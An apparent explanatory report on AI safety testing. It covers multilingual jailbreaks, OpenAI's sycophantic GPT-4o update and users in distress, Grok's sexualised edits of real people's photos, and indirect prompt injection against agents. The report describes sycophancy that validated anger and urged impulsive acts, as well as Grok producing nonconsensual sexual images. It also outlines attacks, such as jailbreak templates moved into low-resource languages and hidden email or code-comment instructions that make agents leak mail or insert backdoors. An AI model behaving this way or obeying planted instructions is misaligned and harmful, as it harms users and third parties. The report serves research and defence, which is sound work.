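The samples are small. The Kiswahili figure comes from 30 conversations, 19 of which turned harmful. Even if all 30 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 78%. The testers also judged their own conversations. By the time the paper appeared in May, newer models had replaced the ones they tested.

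### Why a refusal may not carry over

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked inside four small open models instead of counting harmful answers. A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers as it processes it. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, r, is a direction that earlier research had linked to refusing. They then calculated the same difference, d, for prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and measured how much of the English signal remained:

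retained share = (r · d) / (r · r) × 100%.

The retained share measures how strongly harmful prompts in another language push the model towards refusal, as a percentage of the effect of English ones. A negative share means they push it away from refusal. For Swahili in the Llama model, the product was 4.73, compared with 17.32 for English, so the retained share was about 27%. This was by far the best result. Nearly every other combination of model and language retained less than 10%, and several were negative.

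The models represented literal translations and versions rewritten for local culture almost identically, so cultural references alone can't explain the loss. *Minionese*, a benchmark of 18 languages, offers a similar explanation, that the refusal mechanism is intact but harmful content in low-resource languages doesn't trigger it. The benchmark divides the languages into four tiers by resources, and safety drops sharply between the second and third.

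A low retained share could also mean that the model didn't understand the prompt. Amharic has its own script, and these models break it into many small fragments, which may distort the measurement. But native speakers who read the outputs found a case in which Mistral's model complied with a harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili, so it must have understood that request. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Their models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and had no explicit safety training in African languages, so the results suggest how safeguards fail but don't show how often they fail in a leading commercial model.

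### Refused, harmful or beside the point

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in seven African languages and sorted their answers into three groups: harmful, refused, and "deflected". A deflected answer neither helped nor refused, usually because the model seemed not to understand. On average across 16 models, harmful answers rose only from 15.8% in English to 17.2% in the African languages. Refusals fell from 78% to 63%, and deflections rose from 6% to 20%.

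A lab that counted only harmful answers would see almost no problem in these averages. There are also large differences between models that the averages don't show. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers to 100 requests that human translators had checked and corrected.

| Model | English | Swahili | Hausa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 9 | 8 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
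| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 11 | 34 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Anthropic's Haiku and Opus models look equally safe in English, but in Yoruba, Haiku gave harmful answers about eight times as often as Opus. Haiku is the smaller, cheaper model, and the version tested was also older, so either size or age could explain the gap. Developers of free or low-cost apps have good reason to choose a cheap model, so many Yoruba speakers may well encounter Haiku rather than Opus. The exact figures are uncertain because an automated judge labelled the answers. When native speakers checked a sample from other models, the judge's labels matched theirs on only 61% of Yoruba answers.

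The researchers also adapted the requests to African settings. For example, they changed a request for ways to cheat in online exams into one about how schools cheat in two national exams in Uganda. They then wrote new requests with people based in Nigeria, and deliberately made this set harder by removing requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 2% of the original requests, 11% of the adapted ones and 20% of the new ones, all in English. On the new set, it did worse in English than in any of the African languages. Even a red team working entirely in English could have found many of these failures if it had included someone who knew what people in Nigeria or Uganda might ask.

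Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, found a larger language gap in older or smaller models. They sent six models 400 openly harmful requests in each of English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and had native speakers score a 30% sample of the answers. GPT-4o mini refused 47% of the English requests but only 1% of the Yoruba ones, and the share of its answers that were harmful rose from 18% to 41%.

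Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers to only 1% of the Yoruba requests, the lowest rate in the study. But it understood only 8% of them, so the low rate is weak evidence that it is safe. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% and gave harmful answers to 6%, so a model can understand Yoruba and still be fairly safe in it.

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request may become less safe when it learns the language better. On the newly written Amharic requests in *TukaBench*, Grok 3 deflected about 50% of the time and Grok 4.3 deflected 27% of the time, while harmful answers rose from 13% to 18%. In the other languages, harmful answers fell between the two versions. A lab that improves a model's Amharic therefore needs to repeat its safety tests in Amharic, even if the old results looked good.

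### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they test different models. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) sent 200 plain harmful requests to six models in ten languages. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to at most 8% of the requests in every language. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so for 6% in English and 54% in Bengali. Researchers who test small open models can therefore find a severe language problem that hardly shows up in tests of large commercial ones.

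The effect of language also depends on the type of attack. Atil and colleagues repeated the requests inside a jailbreak template, which includes rules such as never starting an answer with "Sorry". Claude Sonnet 4 then gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave them 47.5% of the time in Swahili, 45% in Chinese and 44% in Turkish. GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 15% of the time in English and 82% in Bengali. When the researchers instead rewrote the requests as logical formulas, GPT-4o gave more unsafe answers in English (61%) than in Spanish (44%).

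Red teams that choose languages separately from attack methods can leave the worst combinations untested. For example, a team could find that a model refuses plain harmful requests in Swahili and a jailbreak template in English, but never discover that the template works in Swahili. The danger extends to languages with far more training text than Swahili, such as Chinese and Turkish.

Researchers also define harm differently. Anyanwu and colleagues included answers that promote stereotypes, even overly positive ones about an ethnic group. Marx and Dunaiski counted misinformation, harassment, dangerous acts, illegal activities and exploitation. A model could therefore do badly in one study and well in the other even if it treats the language the same way in both.

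Labeling an answer harmful also doesn't show that it would be useful to a criminal. Unlike the British tests of biological jailbreaks, the language studies didn't require accurate answers, so a Yoruba answer with dangerous but wrong instructions could count as a success. Accuracy matters a great deal to someone making a weapon, but much less to someone who wants an insulting post about a rival ethnic group.

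Together, the results suggest that translation alone no longer gets much past the strongest models, but can still help attackers a lot against cheaper models or when combined with another attack. None of these studies covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released this autumn.

### When the judge misreads the answer

Labs use automated judges because people can't read millions of answers. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore-led exercise in which government institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and elsewhere tested how well one such judge works across languages. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Human annotators then checked the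 judge's labels.

Safety in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English results, according to the human labels. Defences against jailbreaking were the weakest, and at least one of the models handled only about half of the jailbreak prompts acceptably in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

The judge and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Most often, the model had opened with a warning but then given harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the test would require. The judge rated this answer acceptable, but the human annotator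 disagreed.

Errors of this kind make a model look safer than it is, and they are as large as the differences between languages that the judge is supposed to measure. Japanese has plenty of training text, so a lab can't assume that its judge works well in every widely used language. The results come from a single run with few annotators per language, so the ranking of languages is uncertain. But a lab that relies on an automated judge should at least have native speakers check a sample in each language it reports on.

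### Five models out of twenty-four

Companies have advertised multilingual models more often than they have reported testing those models' safety in multiple languages. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. Of the 24 models with a system report, 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports mentioned both safety training and red-teaming in multiple languages.

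The count covers what companies reported in 2025, and some may have tested more than they published. But reporting hadn't obviously changed by September 2026, when neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's main system card had a safety heading that named a language. Commercial incentives could easily produce this pattern, since a long list of supported languages attracts customers but few will choose a model because the lab tested its refusals in a language like Chichewa.

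Academic researchers have also neglected languages other than English, even though they have no chatbot to sell. Yong and colleagues counted 118 safety papers about English alone at the main language-technology conferences and workshops in 2024, and 35 about other languages or multiple languages. About half of the English-only papers in their survey never named the language they studied. English is easier for both universities and companies to work with because it has more test material and more qualified reviewers.

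Yong and colleagues want developers to publish a model's score in its worst language along with its average. They support this with older data on ten languages, in which ChatGPT had the best average harmlessness score, 85.6, but scored only 62.6 in Bengali. Google's PaLM 2 averaged 82.2 and never fell below 70.1. A company choosing a chatbot for customers in Bangladesh would learn little from the averages.

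Governments and companies discussed the subject at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are voluntary. Under one of them, organisations and governments will collaborate on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for testing in under-represented languages, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*.

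Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome this as the first commitment of its kind but warn that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent testers, published results and a role for local experts from the start. A company could easily keep a promise to help build test material without testing any particular model. Publishing safety results for each supported language would be a much clearer sign that it had acted on the commitment.

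### The cost of adding a language

Testing a model for insults or scams in a new language takes native speakers who can write realistic prompts and judge the answers. To test whether the model helps with weapons, those speakers must also be experts in chemistry, biology or nuclear science. The Frontier Model Forum names the shortage of such people as one of the main difficulties. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 100,000 has the right training in virology. A language with 10 million speakers would have 100 of them, and a lab would still have to find some who wanted the work and could be trusted with dangerous material.

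The need for secrecy adds other costs, because translators and translation services see the prompts, which may contain details that would help an attacker. Export-control laws may also limit which countries' citizens can handle the prompts. Reusing translated English tests is cheaper, but a model may have seen the English originals in training, and translated questions can miss purely local dangers. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a country with weak controls on biological materials, where an answer that seems low-risk elsewhere could really help an attacker.

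Most of the cost of red-teaming a model in a language doesn't depend on how many people speak it. If a proper test cost a hypothetical $200,000, that would be one cent per user for a language with 20 million users and $2 per user for one with 100,000. A lab that cared equally about every user could therefore reasonably start with the larger language. But a lab that considers revenue has another reason to put off the smaller one, because its speakers may also be poorer and buy fewer subscriptions.

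In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum suggested dividing languages into three tiers. Labs would test the full range of dangerous abilities in priority languages. They would choose these by number of speakers, presence of dangerous actors, variety of language families and scripts, and available resources. They would run basic tests in a wider group of languages. For low-resource languages, they would set a minimum level of safety and fund research.

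For jailbreaks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends covering more languages than the tiers would otherwise require, because an attacker can use any language, even one that few customers use. Without this exception, labs following the tiers would pay the least attention to the languages in which safety training is probably weakest. The brief doesn't specify how many more languages labs should cover. It deals only with weapons and advanced cyberattacks, not with scams and harassment, which speakers of small languages are much more likely to encounter.

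### Attackers who switch and people who don't

An English speaker who switches to Zulu to get around a safeguard will probably machine-translate both the prompt and the answer. A lab can imitate this attacker cheaply by machine-translating its existing English attacks, including those that use jailbreak templates, into every language the model can read. Bad translations make the test more realistic, because the attacker's translations will probably be bad too. If a dangerous answer becomes useless in translation, the attacker has gained little. The lab should also test the model and its filters separately, since the Frontier Model Forum says it is still unclear which fails outside English.

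The threat reports describe no attacker who switched languages to find weaker safeguards. That is some reason to give defences against language switching lower priority than other work, although in biology a single successful attempt could be enough to cause serious harm.

Machine-translated attacks are a poor test of the risks to people who use a model in their own language. These users write naturally, mix in English words, and ask about local schools, medicines and politicians. A harmful answer can hurt them even if they never tried to bypass the model's safeguards, and a criminal who speaks their language can use the model against them. To test for these risks, a lab needs native speakers to write the prompts. It also needs to count irrelevant answers as failures, because an unrelated reply does not protect someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together.

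More refusals won't necessarily help these users. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with copies whose refusal mechanism had been removed. They asked both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An automated judge then chose the more useful answer. They measured how much the safeguards reduced usefulness by how often the copy without refusals won.

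The loss of usefulness was usually larger outside English, and most non-English results combined a larger loss with a smaller gain in safety. Much of the loss came from vaguer or less complete answers rather than refusals. One model, Qwen3, seemed to lose little usefulness in some languages, but often only because its safeguards failed to respond. These languages all have far more training text than Yoruba or Twi, and the judge may have made mistakes. But the results suggest that a lab could make its chatbot refuse more in Korean and report a better safety score, while leaving Korean speakers with worse answers to harmless questions.

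## Teenagers, users in distress and people in altered images

A chatbot can fail people who aren't attacking it, such as someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together or a teenager who describes a terrible week. Ordinary users can also harm other people with a feature that works as designed, for example by altering a photograph of a stranger who may never have been the company's customer.

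### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company adjusted the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

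OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of checks before a launch. Automated tests measure mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In-house experts talk with the model at length, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Safety tests can block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, along with some high-stakes questions about suicide and health. A small number of users also try the new model, and OpenAI compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. OpenAI reserves red-teaming for frontier models and risky new product surfaces, so a change to an existing model's personality may not have qualified.

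None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work hadn't become part of the launch process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted it to have.

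Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against good automated results and users who liked the update, and chose to launch. It later said that launching was "the wrong call".

User ratings were a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it trained the model on, and it believes this helped make the model more agreeable. It then relied partly on the same kind of feedback to decide whether the model was ready. If an update makes 50 users in a thousand a little happier and encourages one to do something reckless, the average rating rises, and the reckless user may also have clicked thumbs-up.

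Ratings also matter commercially, because people return to a product they enjoy. But ratings are a sensible way to find unhelpful answers, and the testers' complaint was vague, so OpenAI could have made this mistake in good faith. It withdrew the update within days, without waiting for a court or regulator. OpenAI probably bore a fairly large share of the harm here, since many people who disliked the flattery were its own customers and said so publicly.

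OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It also acknowledged that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work.

### More than a million people a week

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many of these personal conversations involved a crisis. The estimates are shares of weekly ChatGPT users. The numbers of people below are based on a total of more than 800 million weekly users, reported in *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (Zeff, 2025). The last two columns show how often the model's answers met OpenAI's standards on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations.

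| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, because any population of 800 million includes many people in crisis. But even a small failure rate could affect many people. If ChatGPT mishandled conversations with one in a hundred of the people showing signs of suicidal planning, that would be 12,000 people every week.

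OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm before October, when the company added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies that don't involve suicide. The earlier GPT-5 did much worse in the two new areas than on suicide and self-harm, which suggests that the older tests had been useful. But the three sets of conversations may not be equally hard. OpenAI also picked examples that were likely to produce bad answers, which may exaggerate the improvement.

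Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared over 1,800 answers gave a more modest estimate. They found that the updated model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, depending on the area.

### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He died two weeks before the flattering update, so it can't have contributed. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that the company had rushed GPT-4o's safety testing. OpenAI denies causing his death.

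A week after the suit, the company previewed its plans for the next 120 days. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that these included strengthening protections for teenagers and sending conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models, which follow safety guidelines more consistently. More than 90 physicians in 30 countries would help evaluate the models.

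The US Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into companion chatbots that same month. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children before and after release, and how they make money from user engagement. The FTC (2025) used a power that lets it study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose. Such an order doesn't set a testing standard, but a company that has never tested for a harm must tell the regulator.

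The new distress tests became standard on October 27, 62 days after the lawsuit and 199 days after the death. Work on them began before the lawsuit, though the lawsuit may well have sped it up. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the original card, released with GPT-5 in early August, had already mentioned efforts to build better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress.

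Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the states' main charge as making unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of rushing out releases without enough testing, and of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to keep people engaged. A company accused of false safety claims can reduce its legal risk by testing more or by making weaker claims.

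Four private plaintiffs also sued in San Francisco that day. One of the suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died after conversations with ChatGPT. His father believes they persuaded Mathias that he was bound to suffer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on December 1 that the families are still finding out whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible. Even before any verdict, the suits raise the expected cost of neglecting users in distress.

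### Tests for minors in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now routinely test for harm to minors, though their September system cards gave the results only about two pages each. The tests are most useful if the service knows who is a minor, and the states accuse OpenAI of failing to take appropriate steps to find out. If ChatGPT treats a 14-year-old as an adult, good results from the under-18 version are weak evidence of what answers that child will get. To assess this risk, a lab would have to measure how many minors its age checks miss and also run the teenage conversations on the adult version.

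On November 16, OpenAI released a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, along with guidance for developers and support for investigators. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* deals with adults who exploit children. Testing how a chatbot affects a teenager who talks to it every night instead of to friends requires a different approach, in which no tester poses as a criminal.

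### Grok and other people's photographs

In the Grok case, the harm fell mostly on people who hadn't asked the chatbot for anything. Grok is made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which also owns the social network X. The Independent reported that on December 29, 2025, X offered users a feature for altering real photos. Users could reply to someone else's picture and tell Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly.

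Julie Yukari, a musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a picture of herself in a red dress on New Year's Eve. By the next day, users were asking Grok to edit it so that she wore only a bikini. Vicens and Satter (2026), who report her case in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualised photos*, also quote an expert who says he had warned that the chatbot was "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponised".

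xAI doesn't appear to have published any account of testing the feature before launch. Finding the problem would have taken no jailbreak, only a plain request and a photograph of a colleague who had agreed to take part. Perhaps nobody tried. But the company may also have known and launched anyway, or it may not have regarded a bikini as a failure. TechSpot notes that xAI had added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content the previous August, and Musk himself shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. More red-teaming wouldn't have helped if the company was content with what the testers would have found.

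### Counting the images

Requests surged after Musk's post, and Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), in the New York Times, estimated how many were sexualised and reported a broader estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), from the research group AI Forensics, had examined an earlier sample.

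| Estimate | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | 525,000, from January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million (41%) |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Random sample of 20,000 | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear, swimwear or similar | About 3 million (65%) |
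| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% of the sample, no total |

To make its estimate, the newspaper used one AI model to find images containing women and another to classify whether they were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. The Center used a statistical model and extrapolated from its sample to about 4.6 million images. Its sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to roughly 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

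Different definitions probably explain most of the gap between 1.8 and 3 million. The Center included images of men and children, and counted ordinary swimwear. It didn't examine the original photos or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the 3 million could therefore show people who had requested the picture themselves or were already wearing a swimsuit in the original photo. The Center isn't a neutral observer, since Musk sued it in 2023, but even the newspaper's deliberately cautious count was 1.8 million.

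Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed recognisable public figures. Of the people who called on Grok in a reply, for any purpose, 97.5% were replying to someone else's post. In several cases, teenagers had asked for a harmless picture of themselves, and other users then had Grok produce degrading or sexual versions. Automated models estimated ages and clothing, though Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and examined those that appeared to show minors.

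### What X and xAI did

*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that by January 3, Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" in a post. X said it would treat anyone who prompted Grok for illegal content as if they had uploaded it themselves, which placed responsibility on users. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

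X limited image creation to paying users on January 8, which sharply reduced the number of images. About a week later it said that Grok's X account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's app and website still let people make sexual content privately.

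X was also slow to remove existing images. On January 15, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

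### The European ban

The European Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, before the Grok scandal, in a package known mainly for delaying other rules. Members of the European Parliament proposed adding a ban on "nudifier" systems in March 2026. Negotiators agreed to it in May, following the outrage over Grok, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported. The ban has applied since December 2.

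The AI Act ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the conditions under which a provider breaks the law. One is that the system is meant to make such material. The other is that such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and correct reported misuse.

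The second condition gives companies a strong reason to red-team image editors. A provider has to consider foreseeable misuse by its users, and it can hardly judge which outputs are foreseeable and reproducible without trying to produce them. For a large company, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. The company would be paying for harm that previously fell almost entirely on the people in the pictures.

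Much of what the researchers counted may still be legal under this ban. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini doesn't necessarily show intimate parts or explicit activity, even if it humiliates her. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A product tested only against the legal definition could pass and still do most of what Grok did in January.

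### The order of events

| Case | Harm | Publicity | Legal step | New test or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering update | April 24–28, 2025 | Late April 2025 | Lawsuits citing sycophancy, including eight by states in October 2026 | Sycophancy tests promised on May 2, 2025 |
| Users in distress | Adam Raine's death, April 11, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | Raine lawsuit the same day; FTC inquiry in September | Two areas added to standard tests on October 27, 2025 |
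| Grok's image edits | From late December 2025 | Early January 2026 | Investigations in January; EU ban on December 2, 2026 | Limits from January 8, 2026, but apparently no published test |

In each case, the company announced its new measure only after the harm had become public. This is weak evidence of bad incentives, because even a lab that cared equally about everyone would write new tests after discovering new failures. The table also includes only cases where something went wrong, so it would omit a similar problem that a lab had quietly caught before release.

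The speed and extent of the response are more informative. OpenAI took only days to withdraw a model that was annoying its own customers, and did so before any legal action. X took ten days to impose its first limit on a feature that many of its users enjoyed but that harmed other people. By then several governments were investigating, and subscribers could still use the feature. We would expect this difference if companies respond faster to losses they bear themselves. But this comparison covers only two companies, which may have different attitudes to safety. OpenAI also had an older model ready to restore, although X could presumably have switched the editing feature off.

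### Hard to define and hard to measure

OpenAI argues in its defence that harms like emotional reliance are hard to define and so rare that small changes in method alter the results. Suppose 70 in every 100,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 63 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It will flag about 163 people, 100 of them by mistake, so the raw count will be more than twice the true figure.

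The clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, whereas two people flipping coins would agree half the time. This complicates setting a threshold for blocking a launch, because a small difference between two models could depend on which clinicians did the rating.

A small trial before launch won't show whether an update has worsened a model's answers to users in distress. Among 10,000 users, OpenAI's estimates imply that about 7 would show signs of psychosis or mania in a week and 15 would show signs of suicidal planning. Even if the update made bad answers twice as common, there would be too few cases to detect the change. Reliance on the model may also take months to develop, and no lab can observe months of use before release.

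The defence is strong for reliance and rare crises, but weaker for sycophancy. OpenAI had already written down that its models shouldn't flatter people, and a basic test needs no patients or clinicians. Testers can describe the same quarrel twice, once from each side, and see whether the model tells both people they are right. The defence hardly applies to Grok. A tester could have made a sexualised picture of a real person on the first try and seen the problem immediately. Testing with images of children raises legal problems, but a lab can check much of the same behaviour with photographs of consenting adults.

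## AI agents that read text from strangers

Commercial incentives are most likely to lead labs to test for the right harms in agents sold to businesses, because an agent that leaks a company's email harms a paying customer of the lab. Most of the harm from Grok's image edits, by contrast, fell on people who hadn't asked for them.

Even a minor leak can be expensive. VentureBeat describes an unnamed financial firm that launched a customer chatbot without adversarial testing. Within weeks, the chatbot had leaked internal answers to common questions. The firm spent $3 million fixing the problem, and the leak drew regulators' attention.

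### How a web page takes over an agent

An agent reads the user's request and chooses an action, such as opening a web page, then reads the result and chooses the next one. The model receives the request and the results as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between the user's instructions and a stranger's words. Databases once had a similar weakness, because attackers could type commands into forms meant for names and addresses. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, but a language model takes in both the same way.

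Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email, apparently from a vendor, includes an instruction in white text that the user can't see, to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before writing the drafts. If the attack works, the user gets the drafts and has no obvious reason to suspect anything.

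The same thing can happen to a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug in shared code. An attacker leaves a comment in one of the files, telling the agent to add a hidden way into the program. The agent reads the comment, fixes the bug and adds the hidden way in. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks of this kind, using harmful actions that are harder to notice because they are close to the agent's real task. In one scenario, an agent sorting email marks a message about a contract deadline as read, and the user misses the deadline.

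### The lab, the customer and the website

A lab can train its model to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads, and can put filters around the model. Anthropic uses "probes" that inspect incoming text before the model acts on it. Some of its products also have an "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. An attack on those products has to get past both the probes and the classifier. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, 1% would get through, but if both missed the same attacks, 10% would.

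The customer decides which accounts and websites the agent can reach. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* reports that in the first trial of Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude operate a browser, users could limit it to certain sites and had to confirm purchases. Anthropic also blocked some categories of websites, including financial services. A customer who grants broad access to avoid interruptions gives up part of this protection.

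A website's owner controls who can post reviews, comments and advertisements, and whether hidden text stays up. But the owner usually loses nothing when a visitor's agent goes wrong, and may never hear about it. Owners therefore have little financial reason to remove attackers' text, so labs and customers have to assume that many pages will contain it.

### Anthropic's scores since August 2025

Anthropic has published attack success rates for its browser extension since the first trial, and later published them for other kinds of agent. The Opus 5 results below are for the model with extended thinking, which lets it reason before it acts.

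| Date and test | Attempts allowed | Does the attacker adapt? | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, Claude for Chrome | Not stated | Not stated | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5, browser | 100 per environment | Yes | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6, computer use | Up to 200 | Not stated | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th | 57.1% by the 200th |
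| July 2026, Opus 5, browser | 10 per scenario | Yes | 3.7% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | 0 of 129 scenarios |
| July 2026, Opus 5, coding | 200 per scenario | Tuned on earlier models | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| July 2026, Opus 5, computer use | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |

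The August figures come from eWeek and the February ones from VentureBeat, both reporting Anthropic's results. The rest come from Anthropic's announcement and its system card for Opus 5.

Anthropic changed the test between November and July, so these rows don't form a single series. Without safeguards, Opus 4.5 let through 8.0% of attacks in the November test and the newer Opus 4.8 let through 31.5% in the July browser test, a difference that doesn't show the models got worse. Comparisons within one test are safer. In the July browser test, the rate without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for Opus 5. Auto mode reduced Opus 4.8's rate even more, to 0.08%.

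New models haven't always been better at resisting attacks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 let through 29.7% of attacks in the same test, compared with 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. With auto mode on, Mythos 5 also let none through. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for reporting Mythos 5's decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline. It found comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

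A score of zero out of 129 doesn't prove that the true rate is zero, since a rate of 2.3% would produce the same score about one time in twenty. In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

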